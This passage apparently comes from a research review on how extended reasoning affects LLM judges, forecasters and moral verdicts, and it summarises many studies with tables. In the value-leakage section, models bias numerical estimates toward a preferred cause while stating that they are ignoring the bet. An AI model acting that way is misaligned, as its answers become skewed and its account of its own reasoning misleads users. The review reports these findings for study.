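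The researchers ran three GPT-5.6 models on the same recordings at each of six effort settings. They scored the decisions with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", so the rarer answer counts as much as the common one. The table gives the scores for two of the decisions.

| Judge | Decision | No reasoning | Medium effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Feasible? | 67.5 | 64.1 | 61.9 |
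| GPT-5.6 Terra | Feasible? | 65.2 | 67.4 | 62.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Feasible? | 58.9 | 57.3 | 58.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Completed? | 67.8 | 91.3 | 94.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Completed? | 82.8 | 82.9 | 94.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Completed? | 81.2 | 84.6 | 93.3 |

More reasoning made all three models much better at recognising completed subgoals. It made Sol and Terra worse at judging feasibility, though Terra's score rose before it fell. Luna's feasibility score showed no clear change. A human annotator scored 91.6 on feasibility, so the models had plenty of room to improve.

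Sol erred toward judging the subgoal feasible, and more so with reasoning. Human annotators marked the subgoal as infeasible in 15.3% of cases, while Sol did so in 9.7% without reasoning and 5.1% at maximum effort.

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA suggest that feasibility is more subjective, because an option that seems missing may still turn up in an unopened menu. A model that reasons longer can think of more places where the option might be. This explanation is plausible but untested. If it is right, the same could happen when a model judges whether a failing research project can still succeed, since it can nearly always think of something else to try.

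### Following the reasoning in the answer

A judge can also make mistakes by following the argument it is supposed to evaluate. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) asked judges whether answers were correct, first showing them only the answer and then adding the chain of thought that led to it. For one set of factual questions, the judges saw answers from Qwen3-8B, only 23.2% of which were correct.

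| Judge | Accuracy, answer only | Accuracy, with reasoning | Answers accepted, answer only | Answers accepted, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.2% | 33.2% | 57.8% | 88.0% |
| Llama3-70B | 54.0% | 41.4% | 66.4% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% | 74.0% | 44.0% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.4% | 76.2% | 55.8% | 35.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 84.0% | 43.0% | 18.8% |

The weaker judges accepted far more wrong answers after reading the reasoning behind them, while DeepSeek and Claude used it to find mistakes. In one example, a model was asked to name the girl in a Green Day music video. It first placed the song on the wrong album, then reached a wrong name through plausible-sounding recollections. Its reasoning contained no evidence for the name, but a weak judge accepted the answer.

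Reading the reasoning also misled strong judges. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and the reasoning, every judge accepted more of the wrong answers after reading the reasoning. On a harder set of factual questions, DeepSeek-V3.1 as a judge also became too strict with Qwen3-8B's answers. It rejected a correct answer in 18.2% of all cases when it read the reasoning, up from 10.0% when it did not.

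The same leniency can look like an improvement if most answers are correct. On grade-school mathematics, the Qwen3-8B judge's accuracy rose from 75.2% to 94.6% when its input included the reasoning. With the reasoning included, it accepted 99% of the answers, and accepting all of them would have scored 94.0%.

Tu and colleagues inserted true but irrelevant facts into the reasoning chains to find out what persuaded the judges. These facts made nearly all the judges more likely to reject the answer. False statements increased this effect. The judges therefore responded both to how smoothly the text read and to whether it was true.

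The experiment varied how much reasoning the judge read, not how much it wrote. It is still relevant to longer reasoning because a developer might have one model argue at length for a verdict and a second model decide whether to accept it. If the second model is weak, a longer argument could make the final decision worse.

### One rating in place of a spread

Qwen's immediate rating of each LMCA critique was the average of all possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. Taking only the most likely score discards information. For example, a judge might give one essay a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and another essay a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 5. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the means are 7.4 and 6.2, which reflect the judge's preference for the first essay.

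Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that writing an explanation first removes much of the spread in a judge model's scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores on RewardBench averaged 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. When the mean score was used, judges were more accurate without an explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons across four models. When Llama-3.1-8B scored each answer separately, its accuracy was 79.3% without an explanation and 72.7% with one.

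The effect was smaller for the strongest model and depended on the judging format. On MT-Bench pairs where all the human raters agreed, an explanation raised or lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by at most 1.4 points, again using means. When the judges had to name the better answer instead of scoring both, explanations usually helped the smaller models a lot.

These results are compatible with the gains in Jayarao and colleagues' experiment. Wang, Zhang and Choi asked for only a brief explanation, from models that weren't specially trained in long reasoning. A few sentences may commit a model to a score but be too short to check a proof or a program.

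Reasoning can also hide the spread without removing it, as it probably did when Lin and colleagues read probabilities after one chain per question. If $S$ is the score and $Z$ is the chain of thought, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}(S \mid Z)\right] + \operatorname{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[S \mid Z]\right)$$

The first term is the uncertainty that remains after a chain, and the second is the variation between chains. Suppose half of a model's chains end in a confident score of 8 and the other half in a confident 4. The variance of the scores is 4, but a single chain shows no uncertainty. Wang, Zhang and Choi used one chain per verdict, so they measured only the first term.

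Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) average the judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, and then average the results over repeated evaluations. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* tests this on pairs of attempts at computer tasks with checkable results, where one attempt succeeded and the other failed. Using 16 evaluations instead of one raised the judge's accuracy from 74.7% to 77.4%.

### Questions on which people disagree

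On some questions, the right answer is how people's opinions are distributed. Suppose 60% of annotators consider a post hateful. A model that is 95% sure most people would call it hateful may be right about the majority, but 95% is 35 points too high as an estimate of the share of people who would.

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested whether models can predict how much people disagree when labeling hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. They compared ordinary models answering immediately, the same models using a chain of thought, and DeepSeek-R1 models, which learned to reason at length on problems with checkable answers. They tested each approach at five model sizes, with two ways of obtaining the prediction, and with and without examples in the prompt, for a total of 60 setups.

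On items that divided the annotators, a chain of thought improved the ordinary models' predictions in 70% of comparisons. On average, the R1 models did worse than the ordinary models with a chain of thought on all five datasets, whether or not the prompt included examples. For chatbot answers, without examples in the prompt, R1's long reasoning gave an average error of 0.240, compared with 0.272 for immediate answers and 0.202 for an ordinary chain of thought.

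The amount of reasoning probably does not explain R1's results, and training is a more likely cause. When Ni and colleagues forced the R1 models to continue thinking once or twice, the models' predictions rarely changed by a statistically significant amount. In a sample of 40 items, the R1 models usually assumed that everyone would apply the labelling guidelines in the same way, while the ordinary models considered how people's backgrounds might affect their answers. A model trained on problems with one correct answer may have learned to look for one even where people reasonably disagree.

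### Judges built to use more computation

Several groups have trained judges to benefit from extra computation when giving a verdict. Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek built DeepSeek-GRM, which writes principles for judging each request, critiques the answers by those principles and scores them from 1 to 10. It uses extra computation by repeating this process up to 32 times and adding up the scores, so it benefits from many separate chains of reasoning rather than longer ones. A second model can filter out poor critiques.

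Good principles are hard to find without labels. In a preliminary test, GPT-4o scored 76.1% on Chat Hard without principles, 75.9% with its own, and 77.8% when Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek kept only the principles that had led to correct verdicts. Gemma-2-27B rose from 59.1% to 64.0% with its own principles and to 68.0% with the filtered ones. Filtering requires the correct verdict, so it can't be used on an unlabelled open question. The curve showing DeepSeek-GRM improving with more samples combines all the benchmarks, including both halves of PPE, so it doesn't show whether the judge improved at predicting preferences, finding correct answers, or both.

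*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes judges that write a chain of thought before scoring. Their main accuracy figure is an average over three sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, all with known answers. The judges were also used to train another model without access to the answers, and that model improved on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. This is evidence that a reasoning judge can replace an answer key during training, but only for questions with known answers.

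In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge on both open-ended requests and requests with checkable answers. They turned each request into a pair of answers, one known to be better, and rewarded the judge for choosing it. The judge outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini, and it outperformed DeepSeek R1 on some benchmarks. It learned to list criteria, write its own answer for comparison and recheck its verdict. Writing its own answer should help most with mathematics, because a correct solution exposes a wrong one. An essay on free will may disagree with the judge's own essay and still be better.

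## Tests that need no right answer: bias, entrenchment and stability

Nearly every comparison so far has needed a label for each question, such as an outcome, a rating or a preference. But some faults in reasoning can be detected without one. If a witness says he spent the evening at home and later says he spent it at the cinema, at least one statement is false, even if nobody knows where he was. Researchers look for similar faults in a model's answers to open questions by checking whether its opinion drifts in a predictable direction as it reasons, and whether its answers contradict one another or change with details that should not matter.

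### Predictable changes of mind

Suppose a forecaster gives a merger a 60% chance and expects tomorrow's court ruling to move her to either 80% or 40%. If she considers the two equally likely, her expected forecast for tomorrow is 60%, the same as today's. If she expected to be at 70% on average, she would already have a reason to say 70%. A rational reasoner's expected later belief therefore equals the present one, which statisticians call the martingale property:

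$$\mathbb{E}[b_{\text{post}} \mid b_{\text{prior}} = p] = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

The same holds for thinking as for news. If a model's beliefs usually rise when they start high and fall when they start low, anyone could have predicted the changes, and the model should have made them at the start. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, call this pattern belief entrenchment. They test for it by regressing the change in belief, $\Delta b = b_{\text{post}} - b_{\text{prior}}$, on the earlier belief:

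$$\Delta b = \beta_0 + \beta_1 b_{\text{prior}} + \epsilon$$

The Martingale Score $M$ is the estimated slope. For question $i$, let $x_i$ be the earlier belief minus the average earlier belief, and $y_i$ the change in belief minus the average change. Then

$$M = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2}$$

A score of zero is what a rational reasoner would have on average, and a positive score indicates entrenchment. Take two models that start with the same beliefs on four questions:

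| Belief before reasoning | Model A, after | Model B, after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The earlier beliefs differ from their mean of 0.5 by −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The squares of these differences add up to 0.20, which is the denominator for both models. Model A's changes are −0.1, 0, 0 and 0.1, with a mean of zero, so its numerator is 0.03 + 0 + 0 + 0.03 = 0.06 and its score is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.3. Model B's beliefs change more, but the changes have no linear relation to its earlier beliefs. Its numerator is −0.03 + 0.01 − 0.01 + 0.03 = 0, so its score is 0.

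### Stronger entrenchment on matters of opinion

He and colleagues applied the test to six models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama 4. The questions covered three domains. Forecasting questions came from Metaculus and Polymarket, and opinions came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post their views and invite counterarguments. In the third domain, the model acted as the chair of a machine-learning conference, accepting or rejecting papers based on their abstracts and reviews.

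The models reasoned either in a chain of thought or by debating a copy of themselves. They were given either no special instructions, a prompt to think critically, or a prompt to argue only for what they already believed. With a chain of thought, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and domain. It averaged 0.103 on r/ChangeMyView, 0.086 on paper reviews and 0.037 on forecasting. For every model and prompt, it was higher on r/ChangeMyView than on forecasting. In debates, this held in 17 of 18 cases. These results contradict the paper's abstract, which names forecasting as a domain more prone to entrenchment.

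These scores are per reasoning step, so small values can add up. If a model starts at 0.7 on one question and 0.3 on another, a score of 0.103 widens the gap from 0.40 to about 0.65 over five steps, while a score of 0.037 widens it to 0.48.

The prompts made little difference on average. The entrenchment score was 0.082 when models were told to defend their existing belief, 0.075 with no instructions and 0.072 when they were told to think critically. DeepSeek R1, the only one of the six models whose developer had trained it to reason at length, was significantly less entrenched than the others. Because He and colleagues did not vary how much each model reasoned, they can't say whether a larger thinking budget would increase or reduce entrenchment.

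On forecasting questions, setups with scores further from zero had worse Brier scores. A score near 0 corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, which a forecaster would get by always saying 50%, and a score of 0.04 corresponded to a Brier score slightly worse than that. He and colleagues describe entrenchment as a cause of the lower accuracy, but they observed only a correlation between setups. They found no such link on the paper reviews, perhaps because acceptance decisions are noisy, and they could not test for one on r/ChangeMyView because it has no outcomes to compare.

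### Why a good score can be empty and a bad one ambiguous

A model whose beliefs never change has a Martingale Score of zero, because every $\Delta b$ is zero. The forecasting model that Sarfati and colleagues studied had nearly the same confidence before and after reasoning, so it would probably score well for this reason. A model that adds a random amount to each belief also scores zero on average, if the amount is unrelated to the belief's starting value. A model that always raises its probability by 0.1 violates the martingale property on every question, but it still scores zero because the intercept $\beta_0$ absorbs the shift and leaves the slope at zero.

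A positive score can also be hard to interpret, because it shows that either the earlier or the later belief is wrong, but not which. Suppose a model starts at 0.7 on some questions and 0.3 on others, and reasoning moves it to 0.9 and 0.1. Its Martingale Score is 1, which indicates extreme entrenchment. But if the events it first rated at 0.7 happen 90% of the time, and those it first rated at 0.3 happen 10% of the time, its first beliefs were underconfident, and reasoning has improved its expected Brier score from 0.13 to 0.09. He et al. found that reasoning had a small tendency to move beliefs toward the truth on questions where they could check the answers, so entrenchment and improvement can occur together.

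The way they measured beliefs raises another problem. They gave a second model, usually GPT-4o, the whole chain as a list of steps and asked it to fill in a probability for each, so this judge could see how the reasoning ended when it rated the beginning. If the judge rates early steps slightly closer to yes because the chain ends in a firm yes, early belief and later increases in belief will be correlated even for a perfect reasoner. Other judge models and two human raters gave similar ratings, but the humans did the same task, so their agreement doesn't rule out this bias.

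### Cognitive biases and thinking budgets

A verdict should not depend on an irrelevant number in the question. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested whether more thinking makes models less sensitive to such details. Psychologists attribute many human biases to quick, intuitive judgment that deliberation can override. If a model's chain of thought works like human deliberation, a longer chain should reduce its biases.

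Kraishan used 30 management decisions covering six biases, with five decisions for each. Each decision has a neutral version and a version with something added that should make no difference, such as an arbitrary number (anchoring) or a description in terms of losses instead of gains (framing). The model picks an option on a scale with $n$ points. If $\mu_C$ is its average choice on the neutral version and $\mu_T$ its average on the other, the bias is

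$$s = k\,\frac{\mu_T - \mu_C}{n-1}$$

where $k$ is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means the model moved the way people do. On an 11-point scale, an anchor that raises the average choice from 5.0 to 6.6 gives a score of 0.16. No one has to know the best decision.

The experiment used 12,350 calls to seven models from four families, with thinking limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. No model's bias reliably declined as it reasoned more. Reasoning models were no less biased than ordinary models of the same family. Their average bias, ignoring its direction, was 0.031 higher, but the margin of error for that difference includes zero.

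The range of reasoning was much narrower than the ceilings suggest, because Kraishan also recorded how many tokens the models used:

| Model | Mean tokens, ceiling 1,024 | Ceiling 4,096 | Ceiling 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

GPT-5.1 used the same amount of reasoning at every ceiling above zero, and R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest ceiling. The experiment fairly compares no reasoning with a few hundred tokens or fewer for Claude and GPT-5.1, but the amount of reasoning hardly varied for R1 and Qwen3. The results don't show what effect 20,000 tokens of reasoning would have.

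The models also did not share most human biases. Only anchoring affected them in the same direction as people, with an average score of 0.163. Framing clearly had the reverse effect, with a score of −0.336, so describing a choice in terms of losses affected the models about as reliably as it affects people, but in the opposite direction. As Claude and GPT-5.1 used more reasoning tokens, their overall scores moved slightly further from the human direction. Kraishan suggests that training models to give rational-sounding answers may have made them overcorrect, but did not test this.

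One instruction, to restate every number in the prompt before answering, may have reduced anchoring. The bias fell on all five decisions tested, but by an average of only 0.015, less than a tenth of its size. With five decisions, the reduction could be due to chance.

### Estimates that drift toward a good cause

A model's preferences can also influence answers they should not affect. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentions a bet that sends money to a good cause if the estimate is above a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. A second version of the prompt swaps the causes. The threshold is the model's median estimate without the bet, so an unbiased model would give an estimate that sends money to the good cause half the time. If a model does so with probability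 $p$, its bias is $2(p - 0.5)$.

For Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the bias was about 0.8, meaning that 90% of their estimates favoured the good cause. For GPT-5.6 it was 0.16, or 58%. In one example, the money went to the good cause only if Opus 4.6 estimated fewer than 40 million giraffe spots. It started at 54 million and revised this to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while repeatedly stating that it was ignoring the bet. Each revision had a plausible reason, such as a lower count of spots per giraffe, so the bias is hard to prove from a single chain of reasoning, but it is clear when many answers to the two versions are compared.

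In most of the models, longer chains had less bias. Betley and colleagues found that models reasoned longer when their first estimate was on the bad side, which can produce this correlation even if reasoning doesn't correct the bias. Suppose, for example, that half of a model's first estimates favour the good cause, as they would by chance, and the model stops there. In the other half, it keeps revising, and 60% of these longer chains end up on the good side, compared with all of the short ones.

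| Chains | Share ending on the good side | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 100% | 1.0 |
| Long | 60% | 0.2 |
| All | 80% | 0.6 |

The extra reasoning caused all of the bias, even though the long chains appear much less biased than the short ones. The model would have had no bias if it had always given its first estimate. Something similar seems to happen in Claude Opus 4.7, whose estimates moved within a chain toward the good side of the bet, whether that was higher or lower.

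This explanation doesn't account for Betley and colleagues' finding that Claude models were less biased at higher reasoning levels. The experimenters set those levels, so they could not have resulted from a bad first estimate. Higher effort may therefore reduce bias in these models, even though individual chains drift toward the preferred answer. Betley and colleagues only partly explain how both can be true.

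### Moral verdicts with thinking on and off

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models on 100 moral scenarios, including trolley problems, harmless taboos and policy questions such as whether to allow encryption backdoors. For each scenario, the models gave a yes-or-no verdict and named the ethical framework they had used, such as utilitarian or deontological. Each model answered every scenario three times with thinking off (or, for Gemini, at its minimum) and three times with light thinking, and Madur compared the majority answers from the two settings.

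| Model | Mean reasoning tokens | Verdicts changed | Frameworks changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Thinking rarely changed a verdict. It more often changed the stated framework, which Madur interprets as relabeling the rationale. Some of both kinds of change are due to chance. Within a single mode, a model's three verdicts disagreed on up to 7 scenarios out of 100, and its three framework labels disagreed on 4 to 22. Because the labels are noisier, we would expect more of them to change even if thinking had no effect. Claude's 1% is also weak evidence about long reasoning, because 33 tokens is only about two sentences.

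Without thinking, the five models disagreed on 21 of the 100 scenarios. With thinking, the average number of agreeing pairs of models on those 21 rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. Madur calls the improvement suggestive, since it would not survive a correction for the number of comparisons in the paper. A simpler reason for doubt is that these scenarios were selected because the models disagreed on the first set of answers. If that disagreement was partly chance, a second set would show more agreement even if thinking did nothing. Likewise, agreement on the 79 unanimous scenarios could only fall, and it fell on four of them. Across all 100, agreement was practically unchanged.

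Madur also checked whether verdicts changed with details such as a person's nationality or religion, using ten groups of three scenarios that differed only in such details. With thinking, the number of groups with inconsistent verdicts fell from three to one for DeepSeek and from two to one each for GPT-5.5 and Qwen, and stayed at one for the other two models. On ten pairs of reworded scenarios, the number of inconsistent pairs rose with thinking from zero to one each for Claude and DeepSeek. Most of these changes involve only one group or pair.

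A larger study, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), found that reasoning models remain sensitive to how someone presents a dilemma. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva first tested four ordinary models on 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Small edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as asking the same question again. Retelling the story from a different point of view altered 24.3%.

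They then changed the instructions but not the story. As a small test of reasoning first, they asked for the explanation before the verdict instead of after it, which changed 22.8% of verdicts. But moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, which adds no reasoning, changed 22.5%. The first effect could therefore have come from the change of format rather than from the reasoning.

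Four models built for long reasoning changed 19.4% of their verdicts when only the presentation of the task varied. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also looked for passages in which a model rechecked its conclusion. When the models rechecked a dilemma under all three sets of instructions, their verdicts agreed 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when they rechecked it under none. Different models tended to recheck the same dilemmas, so ambiguous stories probably cause both the rechecking and the disagreement. The gap therefore doesn't show that rechecking makes verdicts unstable, only that rechecking doesn't guarantee a stable verdict.

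### More honest after reasoning

In one set of experiments, reasoning consistently moved models' moral verdicts in one direction. Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, gave models dilemmas in which being honest means losing something. In one, a manager praises you for an analysis that a teammate did, and correcting the mistake means losing a raise. The model either chose immediately or reasoned first, for up to 64 sentences.

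When models answered the dilemmas immediately, they already preferred the honest option about 80% of the time. Reasoning made them more likely to choose it, and longer reasoning generally had a larger effect. Psychologists have found that people, by contrast, tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate. These dilemmas have no answer key, but most people would probably call the models' shift toward honesty an improvement.

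Yuan and colleagues doubt that better arguments caused it. They took a set of chains, half ending in an honest choice and half in deception, removed the stated decision from each, and had Gemini 3 Flash guess it. Gemini was right on about 97% of the honest chains and 53% of the deceptive ones. The chains contained a good deal of information about the decision, although Yuan and colleagues describe the second figure as no better than chance. If Gemini predicted deception for 53% of the deceptive chains and only 3% of the honest ones, then about 95% of its predictions of deception were correct. Still, nearly half the deceptive chains gave no sign of the decision.

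The researchers' other evidence is stronger. When they reworded the question, sampled a new reasoning chain or added random noise to the model's internal activations, deceptive answers often became honest, while honest answers usually stayed the same. They conclude that honesty is the model's stable default, and that generating a long text gives it many chances to return to that default. If so, the improvement depends on the default being good. Longer reasoning would also move a model with a stable but mistaken view of a moral question toward that mistake, much as a majority vote strengthens whichever answer the model already favours.

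### Contradictions between separate answers

ACCoRD, which makes up a fifth of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, tests whether a model's opinions are consistent. Cooper and colleagues ask separate copies of a model about related claims and check the answers against a rule of logic. For example, the probability that A and B are both true can't be higher than the probability of A. Suppose one copy gives a 30% chance that some AI system will be conscious by 2040, and another gives a 35% chance that this will happen and that most philosophers will accept it. The two answers conflict, whatever the truth about AI consciousness.

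The dataset has nearly 14,000 such constraints on probabilities and preferences, of 18 types, all written by models. The index uses only the 567 that Cooper and colleagues checked by hand. Each copy of the model sees only one question, so it can't adjust its answer to match the other copy's. Cooper and colleagues take frequent contradictions as a reason not to trust a model's reasoning on those questions by default. They ran every model at maximum effort, so ACCoRD's results don't yet show whether longer reasoning makes opinions more consistent.

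Even if longer reasoning made a model's answers contradict each other less often, its opinions might be no better. Suppose a model's answers average 40% for the probability of A and 38% for the probability of both A and B, with a standard deviation of 10 points each. Single answers will contradict each other about 44% of the time, by rating A and B together as more likely than A alone. If the developer averages 25 answers to each question, the rate falls to about 24%, although the model's average opinions are the same.

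A model can also appear balanced without considering the question. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave models 18 dilemmas between two values and showed the options in both orders. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 chose the option labelled B in all 20 trials in each order. It therefore picked each value half the time, which the usual measure treats as neutrality. Opus favoured the same letter in both orders on 11 dilemmas through a subscription app, on 7 when the researchers accessed the model directly, and on 4 when they also turned reasoning on. Reasoning seems to have made Opus respond more to the content, but its score on the usual measure hardly changed. That measure runs from 0, for an even split on every dilemma, to 1, for always choosing the same value within each dilemma. Opus scored 0.34 through the app, 0.66 with direct access and 0.64 with reasoning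 on.

*Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models* (2023) tested older models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that have known answers but invite common misconceptions, and found little correlation between consistency and accuracy. A model that has learned a misconception can repeat it across different wordings of the same question.

A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, so a perfect judge would have none. But among imperfect judges, the more consistent one may be worse. Suppose the best available evidence supports a probability of 70% for A and 69% for A and B together. A model that answers 68% and 70% contradicts itself, because A and B together can't be more likely than A alone, but its estimates are much closer to the evidence than those of a consistent model that answers 20% and 10%. On moral questions, a strict utilitarian and a strict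 Kantian could each answer every variant of a dilemma consistently and still disagree about whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley.

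## Training experiments: reasoning trained on judgment, and verdicts used as a training signal

Cooper and colleagues suspect that longer thinking did little to improve ratings of arguments because developers train models to reason mostly on mathematics and programming. If they are right, a model trained to reason about questions of judgment should gain more from thinking. Researchers can test this by training models on forecasts, which can be checked once the outcomes are known. They can also test whether the verdicts a model reaches after reasoning are good enough to train other models, as the training loop borrowed from Go requires.

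### Training on forecasts

Mantic, which builds AI forecasting systems, trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this event occur before this date?" (*Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, 2026). Before training, search agents researched each question and put their findings in a fixed prompt. The model reasoned about the findings and described several scenarios, each with a weight and a range of likely dates, which together gave a probability that the event would happen by the deadline. Reinforcement learning then made responses with better Brier scores more likely.

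The test questions came from a Metaculus tournament in the second quarter of 2025. If a model gives probability $p$ to what actually happens, its score is

$$100\,(1 + \log_2 p)$$

A forecast of 50% scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. Training raised the average score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models. The geometric mean of the probabilities given to the actual outcomes rose from 65% to 69%. Forecasting 18.8% for every event, the share of such events that had happened in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3.

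In a comparison run, Mantic trained the model without the research or the tools for describing scenarios. It gained only 3 points and never reached the untrained model's score with both. But Mantic reports no run in which the model learned to forecast without reasoning, so we can't tell how much the reasoning contributed. Also, the training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025, so some concern events later than those in the test. The test questions were new to the model, but the research for later training questions may have revealed how some of the events in the test turned out.

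In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let their model search during training, so the reward also influenced which evidence it gathered. The model scored 0.254 on 265 questions, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256. The difference is tiny, and on the usual Brier scale both scores are slightly worse than the 0.25 that a model would get by always answering 50%.

### Why rankings reward overconfidence

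*LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger, 2025) used a simpler signal. Two models with 14 billion parameters each wrote two chains of reasoning per question for thousands of Polymarket questions, with each pair ending in different forecasts. The researchers ranked each pair by which forecast was closer to the outcome, and trained the models to prefer the reasoning that led to the closer one. As a control, they trained other copies on random rankings. All 2,300 test questions resolved after the training questions. The table gives Brier scores, for which lower is better.

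| Model | Untrained | Random rankings | True rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 0.221 | 0.214 | 0.200 |
| DeepSeek R1 14B | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.197 |

The control shows that the models learned from the outcomes and not just from seeing more news. But a ranking doesn't reflect the size of an error, and an overconfident forecast is usually closer to the outcome than a well-calibrated one, so the training favours overconfidence. The trained models did make more extreme forecasts. The share of questions on which R1's Brier score was below 0.05 rose from 23% to 33%, while the share above 0.5 rose from 7.5% to 8.5%. The average score improved, but this could be because the untrained model was too cautious.

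A common reinforcement learning method, GRPO, has a similar flaw. It samples several responses to a question, subtracts the group's average reward from each one's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and the model samples forecasts of 90% and 100%. Under the Brier score, the 100% forecast does 0.01 better when the event happens and 0.19 worse when it doesn't, so it scores 0.01 worse on average. After the division, the better forecast always gets +1 and the worse gets −1. The 100% forecast then averages +0.8, so the model learns to be certain.

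Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of a model's forecasts were in the top or bottom tenth of the scale, compared with 7.9% without the division. Their best system had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model, 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for the market. Part of its gain may come from combining seven forecasts per question.

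### Better reasoning or better calibration

A trained forecaster can improve by distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones more accurately, or by stating more suitable probabilities for the distinctions it already makes. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives a formula that separates the two:

$$\text{Brier} = b(1-b) + \sum_j s_j(f_j - r_j)^2 - \sum_j s_j(r_j - b)^2$$

$b$ is the fraction of all the events that happen, $s_j$ is the share of forecasts that state probability $f_j$, and $r_j$ is the fraction of events given those forecasts that happen. The first sum measures miscalibration. The second, called resolution, measures how well the forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't.

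Suppose a model says 90% on half its questions and 10% on the other half, but the events happen 70% and 30% of the time. Its score is 0.25 + 0.04 − 0.04 = 0.25, the same as for always saying 50%. If it learns to say 70% and 30% instead, the score improves to 0.21, although it understands the questions no better. If it keeps saying 90% and 10% but gets better at separating the cases, so that the events happen 90% and 10% of the time, the score improves to 0.09.

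A model can learn to be better calibrated without reasoning any better. In *StartLux-Decision* (2026), a new training objective reduced a small model's calibration error from 5.1 to 3.9 points, while its decision-making score hardly changed (52.49 and 52.57).

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained gpt-oss-120b on 7,076 forecasting questions with five different rewards. Under each reward, a forecaster does best on average by stating the probability it believes. To measure ranking, they used AUC, which does not depend on calibration. It is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that didn't.

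| Reward in training | Brier score | Calibration error | AUC | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |

Calibration improved much more than ranking did. Correcting the untrained model's average error within each range of probabilities would have improved its Brier score by at least 0.110², or 0.012, which is more than half of the largest gain in the table. Longer reasoning was not associated with better forecasts. The model that wrote the most had the worst Brier score of the five trained models, and the one trained on the logarithmic reward nearly matched the best while writing less than the untrained model. The comparison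 uses one training run per reward, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

### Training with and without reasoning

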